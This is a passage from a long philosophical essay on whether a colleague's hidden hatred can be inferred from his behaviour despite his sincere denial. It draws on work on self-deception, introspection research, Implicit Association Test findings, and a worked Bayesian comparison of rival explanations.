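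A dispositionalist of Schwitzgebel's kind can agree with Putnam. The super-spartans admit to pain and have to make an effort not to react, so they have many of the dispositions we would expect. A blog summary, *brains and behavior* (2002), describes Putnam's harder case, in which people feel pain but never talk about it. To make this testable, he imagines that scientists discover waves coming from the brain and learn to decode them. A dispositionalist can still say that these people are disposed to have painful feelings. An interpretationist who considers only outward behaviour has more trouble, and would have to appeal to what these people would say and do if they lost their reason for hiding their pain.

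A super-spartan Martin would invite Ruth to everything, praise her in meetings, and go home every evening hoping for her ruin. Most of us would say that he hates her. So you can hate someone without acting as though you do, and a lack of slights doesn't prove that a colleague is fond of you. But the super-spartans know that they are in pain. Putnam notes that a man can have polio without knowing it, but not a severe pain. His case therefore supports the idea that people can hide hatred from others much better than the idea that they can hate someone without being able to tell.

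Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* considers the opposite case, where the behaviour is present but the mental state is missing. Block starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. He imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and sends the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own, since it only looks things up. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

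One reply is that nobody could build such a machine, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument is about what intelligence is, but it suggests that flexible conversation is good evidence of intelligence in practice. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but he attributes this to its behaviour rather than its inner workings. He compares it to a man who woos someone with lines that a friend is whispering to him, because neither the man nor the machine is really answering the person they are talking to.

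Suppose someone who loathes Ruth writes Martin a script for every occasion when he might meet or mention her, and Martin follows it because he thinks it is office procedure. He would act as though he hated Ruth on every such occasion, but the hatred would be the scriptwriter's. In a milder and more ordinary case, Martin copies a guest list from his predecessor and may be passing on that person's dislike of Ruth without sharing it.

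### Does hatred have to be felt?

These arguments use pain and intelligence, and hatred is not quite like either. It is a standing attitude, so it can persist while the person feels nothing. The psychologist G. F. Stout, in *Emotions Emotional Dispositions*, took "hate" and "love" to mean lasting tendencies to have certain feelings, and he called the more complex tendencies sentiments.

In *Sentiment and Emotion*, Stout adds that nobody can experience a whole sentiment at once. You feel friendship as sorrow when your friend leaves and as joy when you are about to meet again. Hatred should vary similarly. Martin might feel gloomy when Ruth wins a prize and cheerful when her project fails, so if he looks only for hostile feelings, he could miss much of the evidence that he hates her.

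It is harder to see how someone could hate a person he would never feel anything about. On Stout's definition he couldn't, because hatred is a tendency to have feelings. If Ruth's successes and failures would leave Martin equally unmoved, he doesn't hate her in Stout's sense, however badly he treats her. A representationalist could object that a hostile inner state might guide his conduct while something blocked the feelings.

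Broad (1925), in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, warns against picturing whatever lasts between episodes of a feeling as a stored feeling. We know about it only through its causes and effects. Broad says that scarlet fever can leave a patient permanently deaf, but the deafness doesn't resemble the fever.

Broad also thinks that many so-called unconscious emotions are ordinary conscious ones that we would rather not recognise. We protect our self-respect in three ways. We can ignore the emotion. We can recognise it but give it a more respectable object, as when a man who hates capitalists persuades himself that he hates only their special wickedness. Or we can get the object right but misdescribe the emotion. Broad imagines a philosopher who envies the success of a colleague's book and calls the feeling healthy rivalry.

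Martin could use any of these methods. He could avoid thinking about how he feels when Ruth speaks. He could decide that he hates careless work, and overlook the equally careless work of people he likes. Or he could describe his pleasure at her mistakes as a concern for standards. James had already suggested that people feel things without naming them, and Broad adds a reason they might prefer not to name them.

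People can do this out of habit, without a calculated lie each time. Someone with a sore tooth at first deliberately avoids biting on it, and soon does so without thinking. Broad says that people also avoid thinking about whole subjects. If Martin tells himself that he doesn't get involved in office politics, he can truthfully say that he has never thought about whether he hates Ruth. Broad compares this with a thief who pockets a case with a necklace inside and truthfully says that he never touched the necklace.

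However, Broad rejects Russell's view that what we desire is whatever would end our restlessness. A man may spend his life pursuing money and still be dissatisfied when he has it, because only fame would have satisfied him. Broad says the man needed fame but desired money. Likewise, if Ruth's downfall would let Martin relax, this doesn't show he ever wanted it. If hating someone involves wanting to harm them, his relief would be weaker evidence of hatred than Russell's theory implies.

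The coworker also has to distinguish hatred from other states that could cause the same slights. In *A Glossary of Negative Emotions*, Cooperman (2021) reports the philosopher Berit Brogaard's view that hate is a complex emotion made up of resentment, condemnation and reprehension, and that people oversimplify when they equate it with dislike, contempt or disgust. If Brogaard is right, Martin doesn't hate Ruth unless he blames her for something, so merely finding her company tiring wouldn't count.

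Fear can also make someone want to destroy another person, but to protect himself. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who wrote about hatred in the 1930s, thought hatred aims at destruction for its own sake. If Martin is afraid that Ruth will take his job, he should relax when she accepts a post elsewhere. If he envies her reputation, he should mind just as much when another colleague has a better reputation than he does.

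Indifference is easier to rule out. It could explain the missing invitations, since people forget those they don't care about. But Martin remembers Ruth's mistakes well enough to repeat them and is late only to her talks, and keeping this up for a year requires some interest in her.

### When the hidden state is less than a full attitude

Some philosophers doubt that cases like Martin's involve concealed hatred or any other full attitude. Tamar Gendler discusses people who are terrified of walking on a glass platform high above the Grand Canyon, although they know it is safe, and people who refuse to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they know it is only fudge. She says that both groups have an "alief", an automatic, belief-like reaction that affects behaviour immediately and doesn't respond to reasons. The people on the platform, for example, have an alief that the glass won't hold.

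Perhaps Ruth's voice resembles that of a teacher who used to humiliate Martin. He tenses when she begins to speak, and finds himself lingering over his coffee before her talks. On Gendler's view, he could like Ruth, and his denial could be true. But this reaction explains his lateness better than his guest lists. He writes those alone at his desk, with plenty of time to notice whom he has left out, so an immediate reaction to Ruth's voice shouldn't affect them much.

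Crane and Farkas object that Gendler's examples don't require a new kind of mental state. Fear and disgust often persist when we know there is no danger or dirt, and we already have words for both. They think she, like many others, looks for something close to a belief when the explanation is an emotion or a preference.

They make the same complaint about discussions of prejudice. A man who keeps choosing men over women for conferences may not believe that women are less clever. He may just feel more comfortable with men, which is still unfair to the women. Similarly, Martin may think well of Ruth and wish her no harm, but still enjoy meetings more without her. That would explain the invitations and the lateness without hatred, but not why he repeats her mistakes.

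Crane and Farkas agree with Schwitzgebel that the unconscious mind is nothing more than a person's dispositions, but they doubt that these can always be sorted into beliefs, desires and preferences. Juliet might believe that the races are equal and prefer the company of white students, or she might be undecided about whether they are equal. We may find one explanation more useful, but her dispositions may not make it the correct one. Crane and Farkas call such explanations models because, like scientific models, they simplify something messier.

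Crane and Farkas apply this to self-knowledge too. In one example, Sally asks herself whether she believes buying dairy products is wrong. She worries about how farmers treat cows, but her children like cheese, and some weeks she is too busy to think about it. She may conclude that she doesn't really think it's wrong, or she may reflect on the same facts and become a vegan. Crane and Farkas say there need not be a fact about whether she has discovered her belief or made up her mind.

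If Martin is like Sally, when he says "I like her" he may be partly settling whether he does. After a worse week, he might have decided that he didn't. It would then be wrong for the coworker to say that Martin had mistaken his own attitude, but also wrong to say that he had reported it correctly. However, Crane and Farkas accept that there are clear cases of finding out what you already think, so the coworker would need a reason to believe that Martin's feelings are as unsettled as Sally's views on cheese.

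### What self-deceivers believe

Many people would say that Martin hates Ruth and is deceiving himself about it. The traditional account of self-deception models it on deceiving someone else. A liar knows the truth and gets his victim to believe something false, so a self-deceiver must apparently believe both the truth and the falsehood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this apparent contradiction has led a minority of philosophers to doubt whether self-deception is possible.

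The puzzle is easier to avoid with hatred, because hatred is not a belief. If Martin hates Ruth and believes that he doesn't, he has a false belief, but not two contradictory ones. The puzzle returns only if he also knows that he hates her. Davidson thought that a person could have such conflicting beliefs if a boundary in the mind kept the person from putting them together.

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that people can usually deceive themselves without secretly knowing the truth. In his view, it is enough that a motive biases how they treat the evidence and leads them to a false belief. His critics point to cases like that of Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in biology but won't look at her test results, hurries away when her teacher tries to speak to her, and feels dread when he emails. They say she must know the truth, but Mele answers that she need only suspect it. If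 he is right, Martin changing the subject whenever someone mentions the guest list would show at most that he suspects himself of something, and a man who doesn't hate Ruth might suspect himself too.

Other philosophers doubt that self-deceivers believe what they say. Robert Audi holds that they say it sincerely without believing it, and Gendler describes their state as a kind of pretence. Others say that self-deceivers' beliefs are indeterminate, or that their confidence rises and falls. For example, a husband may lose faith in his wife when he finds worrying evidence, then dwell on signs of her love until he feels surer than he should. Critics reply that a person who never believes the comforting story isn't deceived by it.

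Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández suggest that a self-deceiver doesn't believe the comforting story, but mistakenly believes that he does. If Martin were like this, he wouldn't like Ruth, but would believe that he did. He would be sincere each time he said he liked her, so asking him again would only reveal the same mistaken belief about himself. The coworker might learn more by asking whom he would choose to share an office with.

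## How well do people know their own attitudes, and do tests for hidden ones do better?

Freud, James and Russell argued mainly from examples that a sincere person can be wrong about his own mind. Psychologists have since tested the idea in experiments, and their results should affect how much the coworker trusts Martin's word. But in many of the best-known experiments, researchers asked people why they did something. Martin could be bad at explaining why he left Ruth off a list and still know how he feels about her.

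### Reasons that people make up

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe the most famous of these experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

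The psychologist Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When someone got stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set one cord moving. The person then tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and solved the problem, typically within 45 seconds. Slightly under a third mentioned Maier's hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said the useless hint had helped them and the useful one had not.

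Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own behaviour don't usually observe what caused it. Instead they pick a likely cause, and they are right when it is the real one. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson gave students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moved students were, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers could have produced their answers without consulting their own experience.

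These experiments don't tell us how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations where they expected mistakes. (Their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.) They accept that we are often right about obvious causes, such as when we say we dislike a stranger because he hit us.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, disputes what the stocking experiment tests. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the four pairs and became surest about the last one, without knowing that its position influenced her.

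*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can know a good deal about how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these answers with how much each feature had really mattered, which they worked out from the choices. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third study that used films. Decision scientists who heard about the design had expected about 0.44 for the homes.

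To test whether participants had simply drawn the obvious conclusions from watching themselves choose, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The choosers still did better, although they were not paid for accuracy. This counts in Martin's favour, since he is in the chooser's position and the coworker has seen far less than those observers did.

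But the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and wanting a good kitchen is nothing to be ashamed of. Their accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tried to predict who would be accurate from reasoning ability, attention and people's own ratings of their self-insight, but none of these predicted it well. So if Martin says he has always been good at knowing himself, the coworker shouldn't give that much weight.

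The two sets of results are compatible. People seem able to report what they deliberately weigh, but they seem to miss influences they would never think to consider, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

### Mistakes about the attitude itself

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They insisted that they disliked him because of his accent and mannerisms, when in fact they found these irritating because they disliked him.

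The students got the cause backwards, but they were right that they disliked him. Martin could make the same mistake by saying he can't stand Ruth because her talks are dull, when he finds them dull because he can't stand her. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say almost everyone would agree that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does.

The evidence that people misreport an attitude they currently have is thinner. Nisbett and Wilson discuss an experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray in which people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to a recording of a calm heartbeat that they thought was their own. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds meant nothing, but they didn't report being any less afraid. In most of the comparable studies, Nisbett and Wilson also found that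 people's behaviour changed without a change in what they said about their feelings.

These people may have become less afraid without knowing it. They may also have been just as frightened but more willing to put up with it, or the fear questionnaire may have been too crude to detect a small change. The coworker faces the same uncertainty with Martin, because a gap between what someone says and does doesn't show which is the better guide to their attitude.

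People make clear mistakes about attitudes they used to have. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, while letting them feel they had a free choice. Many then moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion. So what people say about their current attitudes deserves more trust than what they say about their past ones.

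Choice-blindness experiments come closer to showing that people can be wrong about their current attitudes. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on only about 13 percent of those trials. Most explained why they preferred the rejected face, and some praised features that only that face had, such as earrings.

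But those participants had looked at two strangers for only a few seconds and had no reason to suspect a trick. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead, with a paper survey that secretly reversed some answers. Of the 160 participants, 69 percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just written.

This is more worrying, but it isn't quite evidence of a concealed attitude. Someone who will defend either side of a question may have no settled view to be wrong about, as Sally had none about dairy products. If Martin's friendliness is like that, the coworker could perhaps get him to explain at length why he has never warmed to Ruth, but would learn very little from his explanation.

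### Carruthers on interpreting yourself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011; summarised in Frankish, 2016) that we always find out our own attitudes by interpretation, even when we are right about them. People have a mental system that quickly and unconsciously works out what others think and feel from how they behave. Carruthers argues that we never developed a second system for looking inwards, so we use the same one on ourselves. It can use only what we sense, including emotions, bodily sensations, mental images and the words we say silently to ourselves. On his view, we know directly what we are sensing but have to infer what we believe or have decided, and we do it so fast that it feels like direct knowledge.

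On this theory, Martin can know directly that something tightens in him when Ruth begins to speak, but he can know that he hates her only by interpreting that tightness and everything else he notices. He has better evidence than the coworker, who can't hear his silent remarks or feel his stomach, but he can still misread it.

According to Frankish, Carruthers's theory has the uncomfortable consequence that people like Juliet, who sincerely reject racial stereotypes but don't always act accordingly, may simply believe those stereotypes. They also think it unacceptable to admit this, so they say the stereotypes are false, even to themselves, and then take those words as a sign of what they believe. Similarly, Martin may have told himself "I like Ruth" so often that he wrongly believes he does.

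Some evidence for the theory comes from people who seem to infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Frankish mentions an experiment in which people nodded or shook their heads while listening to a recording, supposedly to test the headphones. Those who nodded agreed more with what they heard. In other experiments, people chose between two things they had rated as equally desirable, and afterwards said they preferred the one they had chosen.

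Quilty-Dunn (2022), in *Unconscious Rationalization*, argues that interpretation alone can't explain results of the second kind. He thinks that doing something we can't justify makes us uncomfortable, because it conflicts with our belief that we are sensible and decent, and that we change our attitudes to relieve the discomfort. In one experiment, researchers gave people a placebo and told them it would make them uncomfortable. They blamed the pill for their discomfort and didn't change their attitudes. If they had only been drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, the pill should have made no difference. And if people do come to prefer what they chose, they are reporting a new attitude correctly, so the experiments give Carruthers less support than they seem to.

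The main objection to Carruthers is that mistakes of this kind show only that we sometimes interpret ourselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, for example, thinks we can also detect many of our mental states directly, and fall back on interpretation when we can't. Carruthers replies that people can't tell detection from interpretation, since the shoppers were as sure of their reasons as anyone else. If we had direct access to our attitudes, he would expect us to notice when it was missing.

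An experiment that would settle this is difficult to design. The choosers in Morris and colleagues' studies knew more than observers who had seen all the same choices, as Goldman would expect. But the choosers could also remember thinking "not another tiny kitchen", and Carruthers counts such silent remarks as evidence that people use to interpret themselves. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has asked people to record what is in their minds whenever a beeper sounds, and some report definite thoughts without any words or images. These look like attitudes that people know without sensing anything, but Carruthers suspects that the reports are themselves quick interpretations.

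### Hotels that refused by post

Martin speaks kindly of Ruth and treats her badly. People did the reverse in a study that the sociologist Richard LaPiere published in 1934. LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months after visiting each place, LaPiere wrote to ask whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90 percent said no.

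The design has serious faults. Whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple, and nearly half of the establishments never replied. The couple were well dressed and spoke excellent English, so they may have been nothing like the guests a prejudiced owner imagined when he read the letter. They were also often travelling with a white professor. And the question in the letter was about a policy, not the respondent's feelings.

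The psychologist Donald Campbell later questioned whether the owners had been inconsistent. It is much easier to refuse an unknown group by letter than to refuse two pleasant people standing at your desk, so an owner with a moderate prejudice would refuse the group by letter but accept the couple in person. Campbell thought that owners would have been truly inconsistent if they had turned the couple away in person and then welcomed them by post.

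His argument also applies to Martin. Saying "I like her" is easy, while inviting Ruth means spending an evening with her. Someone who mildly disliked Ruth would do the first and avoid the second, so the mismatch between what Martin says and whom he invites doesn't by itself show anything as strong as hatred.

### How response times become a score

If people misjudge their own attitudes and act differently depending on who is present, a measure that relies on neither self-reports nor conduct would be useful. The Implicit Association Test is the largest attempt at such a measure. Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced it in 1998, and people have since taken it millions of times online. Researchers call what the test measures an implicit attitude, and what people say about themselves an explicit one.

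The test measures how quickly people sort things. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, used a short version with German students to compare plain bread with other baked goods. The test for croissants went like this:

1. The student sorts 20 words into positive and negative, using one key for each.
2. The student sorts 20 pictures into bread and croissants, using the same two keys.
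3. Words and pictures now appear together for 40 trials. Bread shares a key with positive words, and croissants share a key with negative words.
4. The student practises sorting the pictures with the keys swapped, for another 40 trials.
5. Words and pictures appear together again for 40 trials. Croissants now share a key with positive words, and bread shares a key with negative words.

Someone who prefers croissants should find step 5 easier than step 3, and so respond faster. The score, called D, is the difference between the average response times in the two combined steps, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all response times in both. Suppose a student averages 820 milliseconds in step 3 and 700 in step 5, with a standard deviation of 240. Then D = (820 − 700) / 240 = 0.5, which researchers would usually call a moderate preference for croissants. Dividing by the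 standard deviation stops people from getting large scores just because their responses are slow or erratic. Researchers usually also discard extremely slow responses and exclude people who press the keys too fast to be reading.

D is a comparison, so a student who loves both bread and croissants could get the same score as one who dislikes bread and merely tolerates croissants. Similarly, if the coworker tested Martin on photographs of Ruth and another colleague, Martin could be fond of both and still get a score that favours the other colleague.

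A single score is also unreliable. Internal consistency measures how closely results from different parts of a test match, and 1 is perfect. Goedderz and Hahn report values between 0.69 and 0.74 for the baked goods, and between 0.58 and 0.72 for tests about social groups. When people take the same test again on another day, the two scores typically correlate at only about 0.5. If Martin's score were far above average this week, the best guess for next month would be a score about half as far above average.

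A critic complains on their blog, Replication Index, that the website where most people take the test doesn't warn them that a surprising score may be measurement error. This seems fair, because a score from one ten-minute test may reflect tiredness more than hidden bias.

### What the scores predict

Oswald and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, combined studies that compared people's scores on tests for hidden attitudes with how they treated or judged members of other racial and ethnic groups. Most were laboratory studies, and only a handful took place in the field. The average correlation was about 0.14, and simple questionnaires did about as well. At that correlation, if scores and discrimination both follow a normal distribution, about 54 of every 100 people with above-average scores will also discriminate more than average, compared with 50 if the two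 were unrelated.

In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and his colleagues published a much larger analysis, of 217 research reports with about 36,000 participants. They also found small correlations on average, but the test and the questionnaires each predicted something that the other did not. Results varied a great deal between studies. The average correlation was 0.37 in the few studies with the features that should suit the test best, such as measuring how people treated one group compared with another, and 0.02 in a few studies without these features. A correlation of 0.37 would raise the 54 in 100 to about 62. Both groups of studies were too small for either figure to be very reliable, but the test may well work better than the overall average suggests when researchers match it carefully to the behaviour.

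A correlation between an implicit attitude and behaviour doesn't show that the attitude causes the behaviour. If it does, changing the attitude should change what people do. Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and their colleagues examined this in 2019 by combining 492 studies, with more than 87,000 participants, that had tried to change scores on the Implicit Association Test and similar measures. Many of the studies had changed scores, usually by a small amount, but the team found no evidence that this led to changes in behaviour.

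Most of those studies used a single short session, and a small, temporary change may be too weak to affect behaviour. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the score measures the hidden cause of discrimination. A representationalist looking for the inner state behind Martin's slights would have little reason to think the test had found it.

### Do people already know their scores?

Many psychologists have described implicit attitudes as unconscious, partly because test scores often disagree with what people say about themselves. The amount of disagreement varies by topic. Banaji (2004) reports correlations between scores and self-reports as high as 0.50 for attitudes to social groups and 0.86 for other topics, so on some topics the test mostly measures what people would have reported anyway.

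Gawronski (2019) also points out that people aren't necessarily unaware of their attitudes just because the test doesn't require them to be aware. You can measure someone's height without asking them, and they may still know how tall they are.

In 2014 Adam Hahn and his colleagues asked people to predict their scores. Participants learned how the test works, predicted their results on five tests, and then took them. The tests compared Black, Asian and Latino people with white people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. For the typical participant, the correlation between the five predictions and the five scores was 0.65, so people could tell fairly well which of their biases would be stronger and which weaker.

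*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications and found an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories but 0.37 online, and students did better than the general public. Hahn conducted or closely supervised all 17 replications, so independent ones would be more convincing.

Goedderz (2023) notes that people's results often surprise them, which is odd if they know this much about their attitudes. Goedderz and Hahn think the words people use explain the surprise. Their students predicted the pattern of their own scores about equally well for baked goods and for social groups, but used milder words for the groups. A student would predict the same score as a "moderate" or "strong" preference if it concerned cake, but as a "mild" one if it concerned other people. Similarly, Martin might know that he is cooler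 towards Ruth than towards anyone else in the office, and call this "not being especially close". He would have ranked his attitudes correctly but understated how cool he is towards her.

The predictions might also come from general knowledge. Anyone who follows the news can guess that tests will show a bias against minorities, without examining their own attitudes. But the results for baked goods make this less likely, since people agree less about croissants than about celebrities. In a study of gender stereotypes, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found that people's predictions of their own scores were more accurate than the predictions of randomly chosen others.

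The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*. They suspected that people inferred their implicit attitudes from what they already knew about themselves, including their explicit attitudes. So they created new attitudes in 4,448 participants, using procedures designed to push implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions. Participants' predictions of their implicit scores were either unrelated to those scores or accurate only for people whose two attitudes agreed. Kurdi and colleagues conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people predict them by inference. Adam Morris also worked on the study about choosing homes, which found good self-knowledge.

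This is a better test of introspection than Hahn's, because it removes the clues that people could have used instead. But an attitude created during an experiment may be too new to have produced noticeable feelings. The experiment also leaves open whether people know their ordinary implicit attitudes. If Martin correctly infers from a year of sinking feelings that he dislikes Ruth, he is aware of disliking her, even if he never observed the dislike directly. Kurdi and colleagues have a good case that people often get this knowledge by inference, but that doesn't show that people lack it.

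Researchers were still divided in 2025. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) finds that people also predict their results accurately on other implicit measures and when asked in other ways. But *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* (2025), which uses the test on a different subject, describes implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to the people who hold them. After the prediction experiments, researchers can no longer treat a low score as evidence that someone was unaware of his attitude without first asking him what he expected.

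Asking people to predict their reactions can also make them more candid. In six experiments, Hahn and Gawronski found that people admitted to more bias after predicting how they would react to pictures of minority groups (*Facing one's implicit biases*). The coworker could try this without a computer by asking Martin how he thinks he would react if Ruth's name came up on his phone. But Martin has more reason to avoid an honest answer than the students did when the subject was croissants.

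## What makes the inference strong or weak?

Neither Martin's word nor a ten-minute test of his response times can settle how he feels about Ruth, so the coworker has to go back to Martin's behaviour. We learn almost nothing from his leaving Ruth off one list, but a good deal from his crossing her name out every month for a year. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily rival explanations could produce the same behaviour, which we can roughly estimate.

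### Weighing several explanations at once

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing your confidence in a hypothesis when you get new evidence. If there are several rival hypotheses, H₁ to Hₙ, and the evidence is E, the rule is:

P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

The prior, P(H₁), is how probable you thought H₁ was before you saw the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H₁), is how probable the evidence would be if H₁ were true. You multiply the two for each hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Exactly one of the hypotheses must be true for this to work.

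Suppose Martin and Ruth were both candidates for a promotion last winter. The coworker considers four explanations for the slights: hostility to Ruth, general carelessness, rivalry over the promotion, and anything else. The coworker has three pieces of evidence: Martin repeatedly slights Ruth, he treats everyone else well, and he kept slighting her after a third person got the promotion, even though his own project now depends on her help. The numbers below are invented, and a real coworker could only guess at them.

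| | Hostility | General carelessness | Rivalry | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Repeated slights | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Good treatment of everyone else | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Persistence at a cost to himself | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Product of the column | 0.0336 | 0.0054 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 |
| Probability after the evidence | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

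For hostility, the product is 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0336. The four products add up to 0.0438, and 0.0336 ÷ 0.0438 is about 0.77.

Adding the evidence one piece at a time shows how the probabilities change. After the slights alone, hostility has a probability of only 0.18, well below carelessness at 0.47. Martin's good treatment of everyone else nearly rules out carelessness, but rivalry explains that treatment almost as well as hostility does, so rivalry is now slightly more probable, at 0.42 to 0.39. Hostility becomes the most probable explanation only once the promotion is no longer a factor. It doesn't explain any single fact perfectly, but each alternative explains at least one fact badly.

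If Martin instead treats everyone the way he treats Ruth, the likelihoods in the second row of evidence become 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The probability of hostility then falls to about 0.13, and that of carelessness rises to about 0.77. Martin's behaviour towards Ruth is the same in both versions, so if the coworker watched only the two of them, even for a year, she or he could still get the answer badly wrong.

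The prior also matters. In the original version, the evidence is about 30 times as probable if Martin is hostile as it is if he isn't. Even with such a high likelihood ratio, someone who thinks hostility between colleagues is rare, and starts at 0.01 instead of 0.10, will end at only about 0.23. Two coworkers with different priors can therefore agree about everything Martin did and how well each hypothesis explains it, and still reach opposite conclusions.

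The "other" column is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can say how well an explanation fits before thinking of it, which is van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem again. If "other" includes an overlooked explanation that makes the whole column fit as well as hostility does, the probability of hostility drops from 0.77 to 0.44. The calculation also leaves out Martin's denial, which needs separate treatment.

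### When pieces of evidence overlap

Multiplying down a column assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once you know which hypothesis is true. If Martin is careless, for example, learning that he has slighted only Ruth so far shouldn't change how likely he is to go on slighting her.

That assumption could easily be false. Suppose Martin carelessly copies an old guest list that is missing Ruth's name. This would explain both why she is the only one left out and why she is still left out months later. If carelessness has led Martin to leave out only Ruth, the coworker should expect him to keep leaving her out. If we raise the likelihood of that from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability that he is hostile falls from 0.77 to 0.62.

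Counting the same fact several times distorts the inference more. Repeated slights are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as probable under hostility as under carelessness. If three colleagues each describe the slights, and the coworker multiplies by 2.3 each time, the ratio grows to nearly 13. But the colleagues may all have heard the story from the same person, in which case the ratio should have stayed at about 2.3.

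Dependence between behaviours can also make a case stronger than it looks. A careless man might forget invitations or remember people's mistakes in great detail, but few careless men do both.

### Who else does it, and to whom?

The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people find the causes of behaviour by looking for what varies with it. He thought they use three kinds of information. Consensus is whether other people respond the same way to the same thing, distinctiveness is whether the person responds differently to other things, and consistency is whether the person responds this way every time.

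In the table, the repeated slights partly concern consistency, and Martin's good treatment of everyone else concerns distinctiveness, but nothing covers consensus. The coworker should therefore also find out whether other people leave Ruth off their lists. If they all do, it may be because she has asked everyone to keep her evenings free, in which case we can infer little about Martin from his lists.

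McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested whether people reason as Kelley supposed. She analysed the answers of 87 male students at Yale, who each read 16 short reports such as "John laughs at the comedian". For most of the students, each report came with three further statements, one on each kind of information. The students then chose whether the probable cause was something about John, the comedian or the circumstances, or a combination of these.

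In one version, hardly anyone else laughs at this comedian, while John laughs at almost every comedian and has almost always laughed at this one. In cases like this, 86 percent of answers attributed the response to the person, compared with 24 percent from students who had only the bare report. When almost everyone laughs at the comedian, and John laughs at hardly any others but always at this one, 61 percent of answers attributed his laughter to the comedian, compared with 18 percent from students with only the bare report. Whenever the response was new for that person, the students more often attributed it to the circumstances.

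Martin's pattern differs from both of these. He consistently slights Ruth but hardly anyone else, and few other people slight her. Given this pattern, 35 percent of the students' answers named the person and the target together, compared with 23 percent without the extra information. McArthur thinks the pattern suggests "a more specific habit or attitude" towards that target. The coworker wants to conclude that Martin has such an attitude towards Ruth, which is different from concluding that he is an unpleasant man.

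The increase from 23 to 35 percent is modest, though. The experiment is evidence that people use these three kinds of information, but it doesn't measure how often they are right, because the people in the reports were fictional and there was no right answer.

Kelley's list also has a gap. *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) measures how much an effect varies with a possible cause by taking the probability of the effect when the cause is present and subtracting its probability when the cause is absent. If Martin leaves Ruth off nine lists in ten and the average colleague off one in ten, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If he left everybody off nine lists in ten, the difference would be zero.

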